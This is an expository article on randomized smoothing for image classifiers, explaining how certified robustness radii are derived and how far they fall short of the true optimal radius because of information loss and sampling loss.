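# How close certified radii from randomized smoothing can come to the optimal radius for each input

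## How random noise yields a certified radius

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose answers provably do not change when the input changes slightly. It runs an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network for images, on many noisy copies of an input and returns the class with the most votes. The size of the majority is used to compute the certified radius, a distance within which no change to the input alters the winning class. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gave the method its present form. The certified radius is usually smaller than the distance to the nearest input at which the winning class changes. The cause of this gap, and how much of it can be avoided, depend on how the proof works.

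An attacker can usually compute a change to a correctly classified photograph that a person cannot see but that makes the network assign the photograph to another class. Such changes are called adversarial perturbations. The usual measure of their size is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each coordinate. For images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 distance of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by the full 255 steps of the ordinary brightness scale, a hundred pixels by 25 steps each, or a thousand by 8.

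Most defences against such attacks are empirical. In adversarial training, the best known of them, the developer searches for harmful perturbations during training and adds the altered images to the training set. But the search uses a particular kind of attack, and, as Zhai, Dan and colleagues point out in *MACER* (2020), nothing formally guarantees that the trained network resists other kinds. Even if every known attack fails on an input, a new one may still succeed. Stronger attacks later broke many heuristic defences that had looked sound when they were published.

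A certified defence comes with a proof that no perturbation below a certain length changes the classifier's answer. Such proofs are hard to obtain directly for a neural network. When Cohen and colleagues wrote, exact methods, which decide whether a harmful perturbation exists, had not scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations. Conservative methods, which sometimes fail to certify a robust input, worked on larger networks, but none large enough for ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty by proving robustness for a different classifier, built from the network by adding noise.

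### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Randomized smoothing starts with an ordinary network f, called the base classifier. It adds independent Gaussian noise to each coordinate of an input x. The standard deviation of the noise, σ, is called the noise level, and the original method uses the same σ for every input. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to return on such a noisy copy of x. The probability of that class is the top-class probability, p_A, and the probability of the next most likely class is the runner-up probability, p_B.

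The theorem of Cohen and colleagues is that g returns the same class at every point closer to x than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and its inverse Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. The radius therefore grows with the noise level and with the lead of the winning class. As p_A approaches 1, the radius grows without limit. This makes sense because Gaussian noise can reach every part of the input space, so f can return one class with probability 1 only if it returns that class almost everywhere.

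In practice most authors use a simpler formula. All classes other than the winner share a probability of 1 − p_A, so p_B can be no larger than that, and putting 1 − p_A in its place gives

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is 0.64 when p_A = 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A = 0.99. Cohen and colleagues observed that the votes the winner loses typically go to a single runner-up, in which case the simplification reduces the radius only slightly. It reduces the radius more when the votes scatter. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, stress that the simple formula never gives a larger radius than the formula with two probabilities, and that it certifies nothing once p_A falls to one half. If the winner has 45% of the votes and the strongest rival 20%, the formula with two probabilities still yields a radius of about 0.36σ.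 Votes scatter like this most often at high noise levels.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so one estimates it from many noisy copies of the input and uses a lower confidence bound in the formula. The resulting guarantee has a small, stated probability of error (0.1% in the main experiments of Cohen and colleagues).

A certificate guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer is stable, not that it is correct. If nearly all noisy copies of a swan image are classified as "hook", the smoothed classifier will answer "hook" over a large ball around the image, and the certificate will be valid. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) used this in an attack. It made smooth, hard-to-notice changes to images, larger in ℓ2 distance than the certificate covers, so that the noisy copies agreed on a wrong class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in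 ten classes, with σ = 0.5, the mislabelled images received a mean certified radius of 0.65, against 0.47 for the untouched ones. The effect was weaker on ImageNet, where the attacked images averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61 at σ = 0.5. All these certificates are consistent with the theorem, because each attacked image does sit in the middle of a region with one label.

The usual measures of performance count only inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. On ImageNet, the classifier that Cohen and colleagues smoothed with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of unperturbed test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. More noise gave larger radii but lowered accuracy on unperturbed images. With σ = 0.5, the classifier labelled 57% of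 unperturbed images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 37% at radius 1.0. With σ = 1, it labelled 44% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 19% at radius 2.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. The two classifiers with less noise could not certify any inputs at those last two radii.

Within months, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They used the same theorem and certification procedure, but trained the base classifier to predict more consistently under noise. Certified accuracy can thus improve through a better classifier without any improvement in the proof, so any assessment of how close certified radii are to the true radii has to separate the two.

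The other common measure is the average certified radius (ACR), the mean certified radius over a test set with misclassified inputs counted as zero. It equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using it. A trivial classifier that returns the same class for every input has p_A = 1 everywhere, so with enough noisy copies its ACR exceeds any bound, although it misclassifies every input from the other classes. Because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1, ACR also rewards small gains on easy inputs, though less dramatically. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input lengthens its radius by about 0.7σ, roughly what a hard input gains when its p_A rises from 0.5 to 0.76. Sun and colleagues found that training methods with a high ACR had lost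 accuracy on hard inputs. Their objection applies most strongly to comparisons of training methods. When two proofs concern the same smoothed classifier, a higher ACR still reflects mainly the easy inputs, but it cannot result from lower accuracy on the hard ones.

### Why the worst case has a flat boundary

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, A and B. Let x be an input and δ a perturbation of length ‖δ‖. Noisy copies of x form a Gaussian cloud centred on x, and noisy copies of x + δ form an identical cloud centred on x + δ. The base classifier divides the input space into a region where it returns A and a region where it returns B. The only measured quantity is p_A, the share of the first cloud that lies in the A region. If p_A is more than half, the smoothed classifier returns A at x, and it still returns A at x + δ if the A region also holds more than half of the second cloud.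 We therefore need the smallest share of the second cloud that a region can hold while holding p_A of the first.

The Neyman-Pearson lemma (1933) gives the best rule for telling which of two distributions a sample came from, given a fixed tolerance for one kind of mistake. The rule is to divide the density of the second distribution at the sample by the density of the first, and compare this likelihood ratio with a threshold. So the region that holds p_A of the first cloud and as little as possible of the second consists of all points where the ratio is below some threshold t.

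An exchange argument shows why. Let S be that low-ratio region, and let F be any other region with the same share of the first cloud. Then the part of F outside S and the part of S outside F have the same share, m, of the first cloud. The ratio is above t on the part of F outside S, so that part holds more than tm of the second cloud. The ratio is at most t on the part of S outside F, so that part holds at most tm. Replacing the part of F outside S with the part of S outside F turns F into S and can only reduce the share of the second cloud, so no region with the same share of the first cloud is worse for the defender than S.

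For two Gaussian clouds with the same σ the likelihood ratio at a point z works out as

exp( (2 δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²) / 2σ² ).

The ratio depends on z only through δ·(z − x), which measures how far z lies from x in the direction of the perturbation δ. The points with a low ratio are therefore those that do not lie too far in that direction, and they fill a half-space whose flat boundary is perpendicular to δ. Of all base classifiers with the same p_A, the one with this boundary is the one an attacker can flip with the smallest perturbation.

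The rest is arithmetic in one dimension. Measured along δ, the first cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so a half-space that holds p_A of it must have its boundary at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the centre by ‖δ‖ towards the boundary leaves a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖, and the half-space then holds

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

of the second cloud. This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the simple formula. With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, for instance, the flat boundary stands 0.64 away, and after a perturbation of length 0.3 class A still has at least 75% of the votes, whatever the network.

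With more than two classes, the same lemma also bounds how much the runner-up's probability can increase. A runner-up with probability p_B gains the most when its region is a half-space in the direction of the perturbation δ, so its probability rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The general formula for the certified radius is therefore (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), the value of ‖δ‖ at which the winner's minimum probability equals the runner-up's maximum.

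The argument doesn't depend on the network's architecture, training or smoothness, so the method works for networks of any size. But p_A must be the probability of one fixed region under the full noise distribution. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the radius can be wrong if a system discards noisy copies on which the network has low confidence and counts votes only among the rest. In its one-dimensional example with σ = 1, the winning class has 57.6% of the remaining votes, for which the formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.1. Counting the discarded copies in the total lowers p_A to 0.18 and p_B to 0.14, and the formula with two probabilities then gives exactly 0.1. The lemma doesn't apply to the share of remaining votes because its denominator, the fraction of copies that remain,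 varies with the input.

### The same radius from a limit on steepness

Salman and colleagues gave a shorter proof using the smoothed score of a class, which is the probability that the base classifier returns that class under noise, as a function of the input. Averaging over noise makes this function smooth even when the base classifier is jagged, and gives it a finite Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which it can change per unit of distance. But a bound on the raw score is of little use, because the one they derive never certifies a radius of more than about 0.63σ, even for a classifier that is almost unanimous.

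Applying Φ⁻¹ to the score first gives a much stronger result, because the transformed score has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. For σ = 1, the slope of the transformed score is the slope of the raw score divided by the height of the normal curve at Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the raw score at that point. Among all functions with values between 0 and 1 and average p under the noise, the indicator of a half-space has the steepest raw score, by an exchange argument like the one above. Its slope is exactly that height, so the quotient never exceeds 1. Over a distance ‖δ‖, the winning class's transformed score falls by at most ‖δ‖/σ and a rival class's rises by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so they cannot meet before ‖δ‖ reaches R.

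The two proofs reach the same radius through the same extreme case but generalize differently. The Lipschitz version also covers base classifiers that return a score between 0 and 1 instead of a single class. The Neyman–Pearson version extends to other noise distributions when the likelihood ratio is manageable. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, call it the standard approach but abandon it for noise that combines random subsampling of a training set with random changes to the data, because the ratio becomes unmanageable.

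Before 2019, Lecuyer and colleagues derived a certified radius for Gaussian smoothing from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much one record can influence a randomized computation. Also before 2019, Li and colleagues derived a larger radius from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Cohen and colleagues found that their own radius was much larger than the privacy-based one and moderately larger than the divergence-based one.

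### What "tight" means

Cohen and colleagues prove that their guarantee is tight. For every perturbation longer than R, the half-spaces from the proof give a base classifier that has exactly the measured p_A and p_B but whose smoothed version changes its answer under that perturbation. So if only these two probabilities are known about the base classifier, no argument can certify a larger ball, or any larger shape that contains the ball.

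The certified radius R can be smaller than the true distance to the nearest change of answer for a particular network. The two are equal for a two-class linear classifier, because its boundary is already flat and smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged. For other classifiers, R can fall short by any amount. Cohen and colleagues construct an example on the number line with σ = 1. The base classifier returns class B between about −0.61 and 0.61 and class A everywhere else. At zero, 54% of noisy copies land outside that interval, so the smoothed classifier returns A with a certified radius of 0.1. Noise centred anywhere else lands in the interval even less often, so the smoothed classifier returns A on the entire line and no perturbation changes its answer. R is only 0.1 because the proof uses only p_A, which is also 0.54 for a classifier with a single boundary 0.1 away, and the certificate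 has to hold for both.

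## What the optimal radius is and how far certificates fall short of it

"Optimal" has several meanings in work on randomized smoothing, and a method can be optimal in one sense and far from optimal in another. Cohen and colleagues' formula gives the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone, but it can assign a radius of 0.1 to an input whose answer never changes.

### Three meanings of "optimal"

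A certificate is optimal for the information it uses if no larger radius can be proved from that information. With two classes, σΦ⁻¹(p_A) is optimal in this sense, so improving on it requires new measurements or assumptions.

A radius can also be optimal for one particular smoothed classifier g at one particular input x. This is the true distance from x to the nearest point where g changes its answer:

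R* = inf { ‖δ‖ : g(x + δ) ≠ g(x) }.

Papers use different names for the optimal radius, R*, so a reader has to check what each one means by "certified radius." *Simpler Certified Radius Maximization by Propagating Covariances* (Zhen, Chakraborty and Singh, 2021) calls R* the robust radius and treats the certified radius as a computable lower bound on it. Delattre and colleagues call the true distance itself the "certified radius" and describe the formula of Cohen and colleagues as a lower bound on it.

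Finally, one can maximize the radius over all choices of noise. Each noise level σ turns the same base classifier into a different smoothed classifier, with its own p_A and R*. The optimal noise level for an input gives it the largest certified radius.

For a fixed σ, the quantities line up as follows. Let p_low be the lower confidence bound on p_A that comes from counting votes among finitely many noisy copies. Then, except with the stated probability of error,

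σΦ⁻¹(p_low) ≤ σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ≤ R*.

The user receives the radius on the left. The difference between it and the middle radius is the sampling loss, which shrinks as the number of noisy copies grows. The difference between the middle radius and R* is the information loss, which arises because the proof must hold for every classifier with the measured p_A. It remains even if p_A is known exactly. With more than two classes, the information loss also includes the radius lost by replacing p_B with 1 − p_A, since measuring p_B separately would recover it.

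Nobody can compute R* for a large network, because R* depends on g at every point around the input, and even at a single point we can only estimate g. We can find the exact value of R* only for classifiers simple enough to analyse by hand.

### One certificate, three true radii

Suppose there are two classes, σ = 1, and the base classifier returns class A on 95.45% of noisy copies of x. The certified radius is Φ⁻¹(0.9545) = 1.69 when p_A is known exactly. If the classifier returns A on 95,450 of 100,000 sampled copies, the 99.9% lower confidence bound on p_A is about 0.952 and the certified radius is 1.67, a sampling loss of only 0.02. The information loss depends on the shape of the region where the base classifier returns A.

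If that region is a half-space, the worst case in the proof, its flat boundary is 1.69 from x. A perturbation of that length straight towards the boundary reduces class A's share of the votes to Φ(1.69 − 1.69) = 1/2. So the optimal radius equals the certificate, and the information loss is zero.

Now let the region be a slab, the space between two parallel planes, with x halfway between them. A normal variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean with probability 0.9545, so each plane stands 2 from x. After a perturbation of length t towards one of the planes, the share of class A is

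Φ(2 − t) − Φ(−2 − t).

At t = 2 this is 0.5 − 0.00003, so the answer changes just before the perturbation reaches 2. Perturbations in other directions must be longer to change the answer, because only their component across the slab matters. The optimal radius is therefore about 2.00, and the information loss is 0.31.

Finally, let the region be a ball centred on x in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The squared distance of a noisy copy from x is the sum of 3,072 squared standard normal variables. It has mean d = 3,072 and standard deviation √(2d) = 78.4, and with so many terms it is close to normally distributed. A ball that holds 95.45% of the copies therefore has a squared radius of about

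3,072 + 1.69 × 78.4 = 3,204.5,

which makes its radius 56.6. A perturbation of length t raises the mean squared distance from the centre of the ball by t². Half of the copies fall outside the ball once that mean reaches 3,204.5, so the answer changes when

t² ≈ 1.69√(2d) = 132.5,

or t ≈ 11.5. The certificate is still 1.69, about 15% of the optimal radius.

The ball has a much larger optimal radius than the half-space because the 4.55% of copies outside class A are spread over all directions, so a perturbation that pushes some copies out of the ball pulls others in. With a flat boundary, those copies all lie on one side, and a perturbation towards that side brings many more across. The effect grows with dimension. For a ball in the 150,528 dimensions of a standard ImageNet input, the same calculation gives an optimal radius of about 30. R* is infinite if class B occupies only a slab of half-width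 0.057 around x, for the same reason as in the number-line example of Cohen and colleagues. A p_A of 0.9545 is therefore compatible with every optimal radius from 1.69 upwards.

### Changing the noise moves the target

If the smoothed classifier stays the same, a larger certified radius is closer to the optimal radius R*, because R* is fixed. Changing the noise also changes R*, so the gap between them can grow or shrink even when the certified radius increases.

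Halving σ to 0.5 in the slab example, with the same base classifier, puts the planes four standard deviations away. This raises p_A to 0.99994 and the certificate from 1.69 to 1.92. The optimal radius stays at 2.00, so the information loss shrinks from 0.31 to 0.08.

For the ball of radius 56.6, reducing σ by 2%, to 0.98, raises p_A to 0.9995 and nearly doubles the certificate, from 1.69 to 3.2. The optimal radius also rises, from 11.5 to 16, because the mean squared distance of the noisy copies from x falls to 0.98² × 3,072 = 2,950, so t² can reach about 254 before the answer changes. The information loss grows from about 10 to about 13, although the certificate now covers 20% of the optimal radius instead of 15%.

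In practice, developers usually retrain the base classifier for each noise level, which changes R* further. When a method with new noise reports larger radii than the original, the improvement can be real and useful, since users want large certified radii however they are obtained, but it is only weak evidence that the gap has shrunk. Only a method that proves more about an unchanged smoothed classifier is certain to reduce the gap.

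### The perfect certificate

In *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022) state the information loss in a general form. Responding to theorems that limit what smoothing can certify in high dimension, they argue that these limits come from current proofs rather than from smoothing itself.

They fix the length ε of the perturbation and ask how low the probability of the winning class can fall. The "perfect certificate" is the lowest value of this probability at any point within ε of the input, computed with full knowledge of the base classifier. The ordinary certificate is the lowest value over all base classifiers with the same p_A. The underestimation function is the perfect certificate minus the ordinary one, so it measures the information loss in probability instead of distance. The optimal radius is the ε at which the perfect certificate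 falls to one half.

In the running example, with ε = 1.69, the ordinary certificate is 0.50 for all three shapes. The perfect certificate is also 0.50 for the half-space, so the underestimation is zero. For the slab it is Φ(0.31) − Φ(−3.69) = 0.62, an underestimation of 0.12. For the ball it is about 0.95, an underestimation of 0.45. A perturbation of this size lowers the ball's majority by less than half a percentage point, although the ordinary certificate cannot rule out a tie.

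Ettedgui and colleagues prove how the underestimation depends on curvature for a family of cone-shaped decision boundaries. They use noise that is uniform over a ball of radius r, not Gaussian. The base classifier returns the losing class inside a cone whose tip is at the input, and the winning class everywhere else. The angle θ between the cone's axis and its side sets the curvature. The boundary is almost flat when θ is near 90°, and the cone is very narrow when θ is near 0°. By reflecting one part of the noise ball onto another, they show that the most harmful perturbation of size ε is along the axis. The underestimation falls steadily as θ grows and reaches zero at θ = arccos(ε/(2r)), which is just short of 90° when the perturbation is small compared with the noise. As θ approaches 0°, the underestimation approaches the share of the displaced noise ball that lies outside the original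 one. For any fixed ε and r, that share tends to 1 as the dimension grows.

This happens because uniform noise never leaves its ball. No noisy copy of x lands in the newly covered part of the displaced ball, so the proof must assume that the base classifier returns the losing class there. In two dimensions, this assumption weakens the guarantee only slightly. If ε is a tenth of r, the new part is about 6% of the displaced ball. But a high-dimensional ball has most of its volume near its surface, and in 3,072 dimensions the same displacement makes the new part more than 99% of the ball. At θ = 0° the cone has vanished and the classifier returns the winning class everywhere, yet the ordinary certificate guarantees that class less than 1% of the votes. Ettedgui and colleagues simulated the angles in between and found large underestimates at almost every θ when the dimension was high.

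This extreme result doesn't carry over directly to Gaussian noise, which has no edge. If the base classifier returns one class everywhere, then p_A = 1 and the Gaussian certificate is infinite, which matches the optimal radius. But the certificate can still fall far short, as it does for a cone with θ = 45° in 3,072 dimensions. With σ = 1, the optimal radius is about 55, because the noise typically lies that far from the axis and the perturbation must be equally long to bring it inside the cone. The cone contains less than 10⁻⁴⁶⁰ of the noise, so the exact p_A would certify a radius of about 46. No feasible number of copies can establish a p_A that close to 1, however, and if 100,000 copies all agree, the certified radius is 3.8. Most of the gap is sampling loss, whereas in the ball example almost all of it was information loss.

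To test whether real networks have boundaries of the harmful kind, Ettedgui and colleagues measured how p_A changes when the noise ball grows. They reason that the worst classifier for a given p_A returns the winning class only inside the noise ball, so its p_A must fall as the ball grows. If a real network's p_A rises instead, the network is not the worst case. They took three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise of radius 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 and increased the radius by 0.05 at each test image. For nearly half of the correctly classified images, p_A rose.

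This suggests, but does not quite prove, that the certificate is loose. A worst-case classifier has to return the losing class only in the region that the displaced ball newly covers. It can return the winning class everywhere else outside the original ball, and in high dimension its p_A may then rise as the noise spreads. The test also does not show how much larger the certificates could be. Ettedgui and colleagues show that measurements under several noise distributions can in principle approach the perfect certificate, but they do not compute improved certificates for these networks.

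### What an attack can measure

The other way to study the gap is to attack the smoothed classifier. If a search finds a point at distance D from x where g returns a different class, then D is an upper bound on R*, while the certified radius is a lower bound. A failed attack gives no bound, since a better search might have succeeded. If the two bounds are far apart, either the certificate is loose or the attack is weak.

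The attack has to succeed against the smoothed classifier g, not just the base network. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) define an attack at x as a point within a chosen distance of x where g returns a different class. They measure the attack's strength by the certified radius of the wrong answer at that point. This radius also helps measure the gap between the certified and optimal radii at x. If the point is at distance D from x and its wrong answer is certified over a radius ρ, g's answer must change within distance D − ρ of x.

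Attacking the base classifier can give a distance that is much too short or much too long. A small pocket of the wrong class next to the input fools the base classifier but barely affects a vote over noisy copies. In the example of the ball the error goes the other way: the boundary of the base classifier is 56.6 from the input, while the smoothed classifier changes its answer at 11.5. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing Under Attack*, explain the shift with an approximation from reliability engineering. For an input at distance βσ from the base classifier's boundary, the probability that noise carries it across is roughly

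Φ(−β) × ∏ 1/√(1 + βκᵢ),

where the κᵢ are the curvatures of the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the product is 1 and the two boundaries coincide. If it curves around the input, the κᵢ are negative, more noise crosses, and the smoothed boundary lies closer to the input. If it curves away, the smoothed boundary lies further out. In one of their examples, an attack on an undefended ImageNet network found a point on the network's boundary, and the smoothed boundary lay a further 4.0 along the same line.

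An attack on the smoothed classifier is harder to run. The most effective attacks follow gradients, but a count of votes is a step function whose gradient is zero almost everywhere. The attacker therefore has to replace each vote with a smooth score and average its gradient over many noisy copies at every step of the search. The attacker also has to confirm with a statistical test that the smoothed classifier returns another class at the final point.

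### Measurements of the gap

Maho and colleagues avoided gradients by using three black-box attacks, which use only the class that the classifier returns. They attacked 200 ImageNet images with up to 2,000 queries each. They smoothed either a standard network, with σ = 0.05 or 0.15, or a version retrained on noisy images, with σ = 0.25. On average, the attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times as long as the certified radii.

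This factor reflects the attacks and the sampling more than the proof. Maho and colleagues found that the attacks needed longer perturbations when the classifier voted over fewer noisy copies. R* doesn't depend on the number of copies, so part of the measured distance must come from the attacks' difficulty in finding short perturbations. With few copies, the answer near the boundary varies from one query to the next, which causes errors in the binary search that all three attacks use to locate the boundary. The small noise levels also kept the certified radii small. With σ = 0.05, even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only 0.19.

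Delattre and colleagues compared certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with accuracy under 40 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that repeatedly moves the input a short step in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Their base classifier was a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, which they trained with σ = 0.5 and smoothed with σ = 0.12. Accuracy under attack was clearly higher than certified accuracy. Accuracy computed from a radius that used an estimate of the network's local steepness was closer to accuracy under attack, but that radius is not a certificate because the estimate may be too low.

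This gap also reflects limits in both the certificate and the attack. Delattre and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, so at σ = 0.12 the formula can't certify a radius above about 0.38 for any image, however robust the classifier is. They acknowledge that the attack should ideally target the smoothed classifier directly, and that their figures probably overstate its robustness somewhat. Comparing accuracies shows how many images lie between the two bounds at a given radius, but not how far apart the bounds are for each image.

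*Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the most informative measurements. It attacks smoothed classifiers with full access to the network and compares the two distances for each image. The attack uses the certificates to guide its search. While the class is unchanged, no point inside the current certified ball can be adversarial, so each step is long enough to leave the ball. Once the class has changed, the attack moves back towards the original image in steps slightly shorter than the certified radius of the wrong answer, so each new point is still adversarial but closer to the original. The paper also runs PGD against the same classifiers.

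The table gives the share of correctly classified images whose classification each attack changed. For those images, it also gives the median percentage by which the attack distance exceeded the certified radius. An excess of 100% means the attack distance was twice the certified radius. MNIST is a collection of small images of handwritten digits.

| Data set | σ | Certificate-guided attack: success | Median excess | PGD: success | Median excess |
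|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| MNIST | 1.0 | 97% | 90% | 99% | 123% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 56% | 92% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 56% | 99% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 127% | 82% | 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 157% | 91% | 188% |

For half of the successfully attacked CIFAR-10 images, the optimal radius was at most 1.56 times the certified radius, so the certificate covered at least 64% of the optimal radius after both sampling loss and information loss. The attack succeeded on more than 90% of the images, so the figure for all images can't be very different.

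The ImageNet figures are less reliable because at σ = 1.0 the certificate-guided attack failed on almost half of the images, and these may well be the ones with the largest optimal radii. PGD succeeded on 91% of the images, with a median excess of 188%, so a factor of nearly three is a safer upper bound for a typical image. The estimates also depend heavily on the quality of the attack. In Cullen and colleagues' tests on the same ImageNet classifier at σ = 0.5, the median excess was 127% for the certificate-guided attack and 4,747% for the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which on its own would have made the certificates look nearly 50 times too small.

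They suggest that certificates become looser as σ increases, but the evidence is weak. The excess rose slightly on MNIST, did not change on CIFAR-10, and rose on ImageNet along with the failure rate. On CIFAR-10, they also found that the relative excess was larger for images with a lower top-class probability, and take this as a sign that certificates for such images have the most room to improve. That may be right, but these images have certified radii close to zero, so even a short gap is a large percentage of the radius. The same caution applies to their results for CIFAR-10 networks trained with MACER, the method of Zhai and colleagues, where the median excess was above 2,000%. The attack distances were similar to those for the other networks, but the certified radii were more than ten times smaller.

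If the winning class filled a ball centred on the image, the optimal radius would be 6.8 times the certified radius at p_A = 0.9545, and still about 4.5 times at the highest p_A that 100,000 copies can establish. On CIFAR-10, Cullen and colleagues found that the answer changed at 1.56 times the certified radius or less for half of the images they successfully attacked, which gives an upper bound on the optimal radius for those images. Around them, the boundary in the direction of the attack must be much more like one side of a slab than the surface of a ball.

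## The loss from estimating a probability by sampling

The sampling loss is small for most values of p_A, but it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. Drawing more noisy copies does not change the smoothed classifier, so any resulting increase in the certified radius narrows the gap to the optimal radius.

### From votes to a radius

Cohen and colleagues' procedure, CERTIFY, first classifies a small sample of noisy copies of the input, 100 in their experiments, and takes the most frequent class as its guess at the most probable one. It then draws a second sample of n copies, usually 100,000, and counts how many are assigned to the guessed class. From this count it computes p_low, a lower limit on p_A that is too high with probability at most α, usually 0.001. If p_low exceeds one half, CERTIFY returns the class and the certified radius σΦ⁻¹(p_low); otherwise it abstains.

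The second sample has to be separate from the first because chance has probably raised the vote count of the class that leads in a sample, so reusing those votes would tend to overstate its probability. A wrong guess from the first sample does little harm, because CERTIFY then almost always abstains. A class that is not the true winner has a probability of at most one half, so its lower limit exceeds one half with probability at most α.

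The lower limit comes from Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method. If k of the n copies vote for the guessed class, the limit is the value of p at which a count of k or more would have probability exactly α. Any smaller p would make a count that high less likely. The method uses the exact binomial distribution, not a normal approximation, so it remains valid when k is close to n.

Suppose p_A = 0.9 and exactly 90,000 of 100,000 copies vote for the winner. The limit is then about 0.897 and the radius is 1.265σ, compared with 1.282σ if p_A were known exactly. The next table gives the same calculation for other values of p_A, again with n = 100,000, α = 0.001 and a vote share equal to p_A. Radii are in multiples of σ.

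| p_A | Radius from exact p_A | Radius from 100,000 copies | Sampling loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.241 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 1.282 | 1.265 | 0.017 |
| 0.99 | 2.326 | 2.290 | 0.036 |
| 0.999 | 3.090 | 3.000 | 0.090 |
| 0.9999 | 3.719 | 3.490 | 0.229 |
| 0.99999 | 4.265 | 3.739 | 0.526 |
| 1 | unlimited | 3.811 | unlimited |

The loss grows as p_A approaches 1 because the radius then depends on how rare the dissenting votes are, and a sample contains few of them. At p_A = 0.99 there are 1,000 dissenting votes, and the limit corresponds to a true rate of dissent about 10% higher than the observed one. At p_A = 0.9999 there are ten, and the limit corresponds to a rate 2.4 times the observed one.

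If every copy votes for the same class, the limit has a simple form. The probability of n votes out of n is pⁿ, and setting this equal to α gives p = α^(1/n). The largest radius that n copies can certify is therefore

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)),

which for α = 0.001 is 3.20σ with 10,000 copies, 3.81σ with 100,000 and 4.35σ with a million. This ceiling applies even if the base classifier returns one class everywhere and the optimal radius is infinite. It explains why plots of certified accuracy fall abruptly to zero at some radius, and because it is proportional to σ it also affects the choice of noise level.

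Taking more samples raises the largest certifiable radius very slowly. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify an ImageNet image with 100,000 noisy copies. At that speed, and if the classifier gives every copy the same label, certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 220,000 copies and four minutes, 5σ takes 24 million copies and seven hours, and 6σ takes seven billion copies and three months. Raising α, the accepted risk of error, from one in a million to one in a thousand increases the largest certifiable radius for 100,000 copies only from 3.64σ to 3.81σ.

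Many inputs reach the ceiling when the base classifier is well trained. In *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) computed certified radii for 500 ImageNet images with σ = 0.5, using a network trained to give consistent answers under noise. With about 144,000 copies for every image, the ceiling is 1.95, so no image could be certified at radius 2.0. When they allowed up to 500,000 copies for some images, keeping the average number the same, certified accuracy at radius 2.0 was 29.8%. Certified accuracy at radius 1.5 was 34.2%, so about seven in eight of the images certified at 1.5 were also certified at 2.0, and the smaller number of copies had limited their certified radii.

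Sampling also affects the predictions of a deployed system, which has to estimate the smoothed classifier's answer by counting the base classifier's votes on noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues' procedure returns the leading class only if a statistical test shows that its lead over the second is significant, and otherwise abstains. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can cause more abstentions without leaving the certified ball by moving the input close to the edge, where the majority may be very thin.

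### Counting the runner-up's votes

CERTIFY uses the simple formula, with 1 − p_A in place of p_B. An input whose winner has 45% of the votes and whose strongest rival has 20% therefore gets no certificate, although using p_B itself would give a radius of 0.36σ. Estimating p_B recovers this part of the information loss but adds to the sampling loss, because the procedure then needs an upper limit on p_B as well as a lower limit on p_A, and the probability that either limit is wrong must be at most α.

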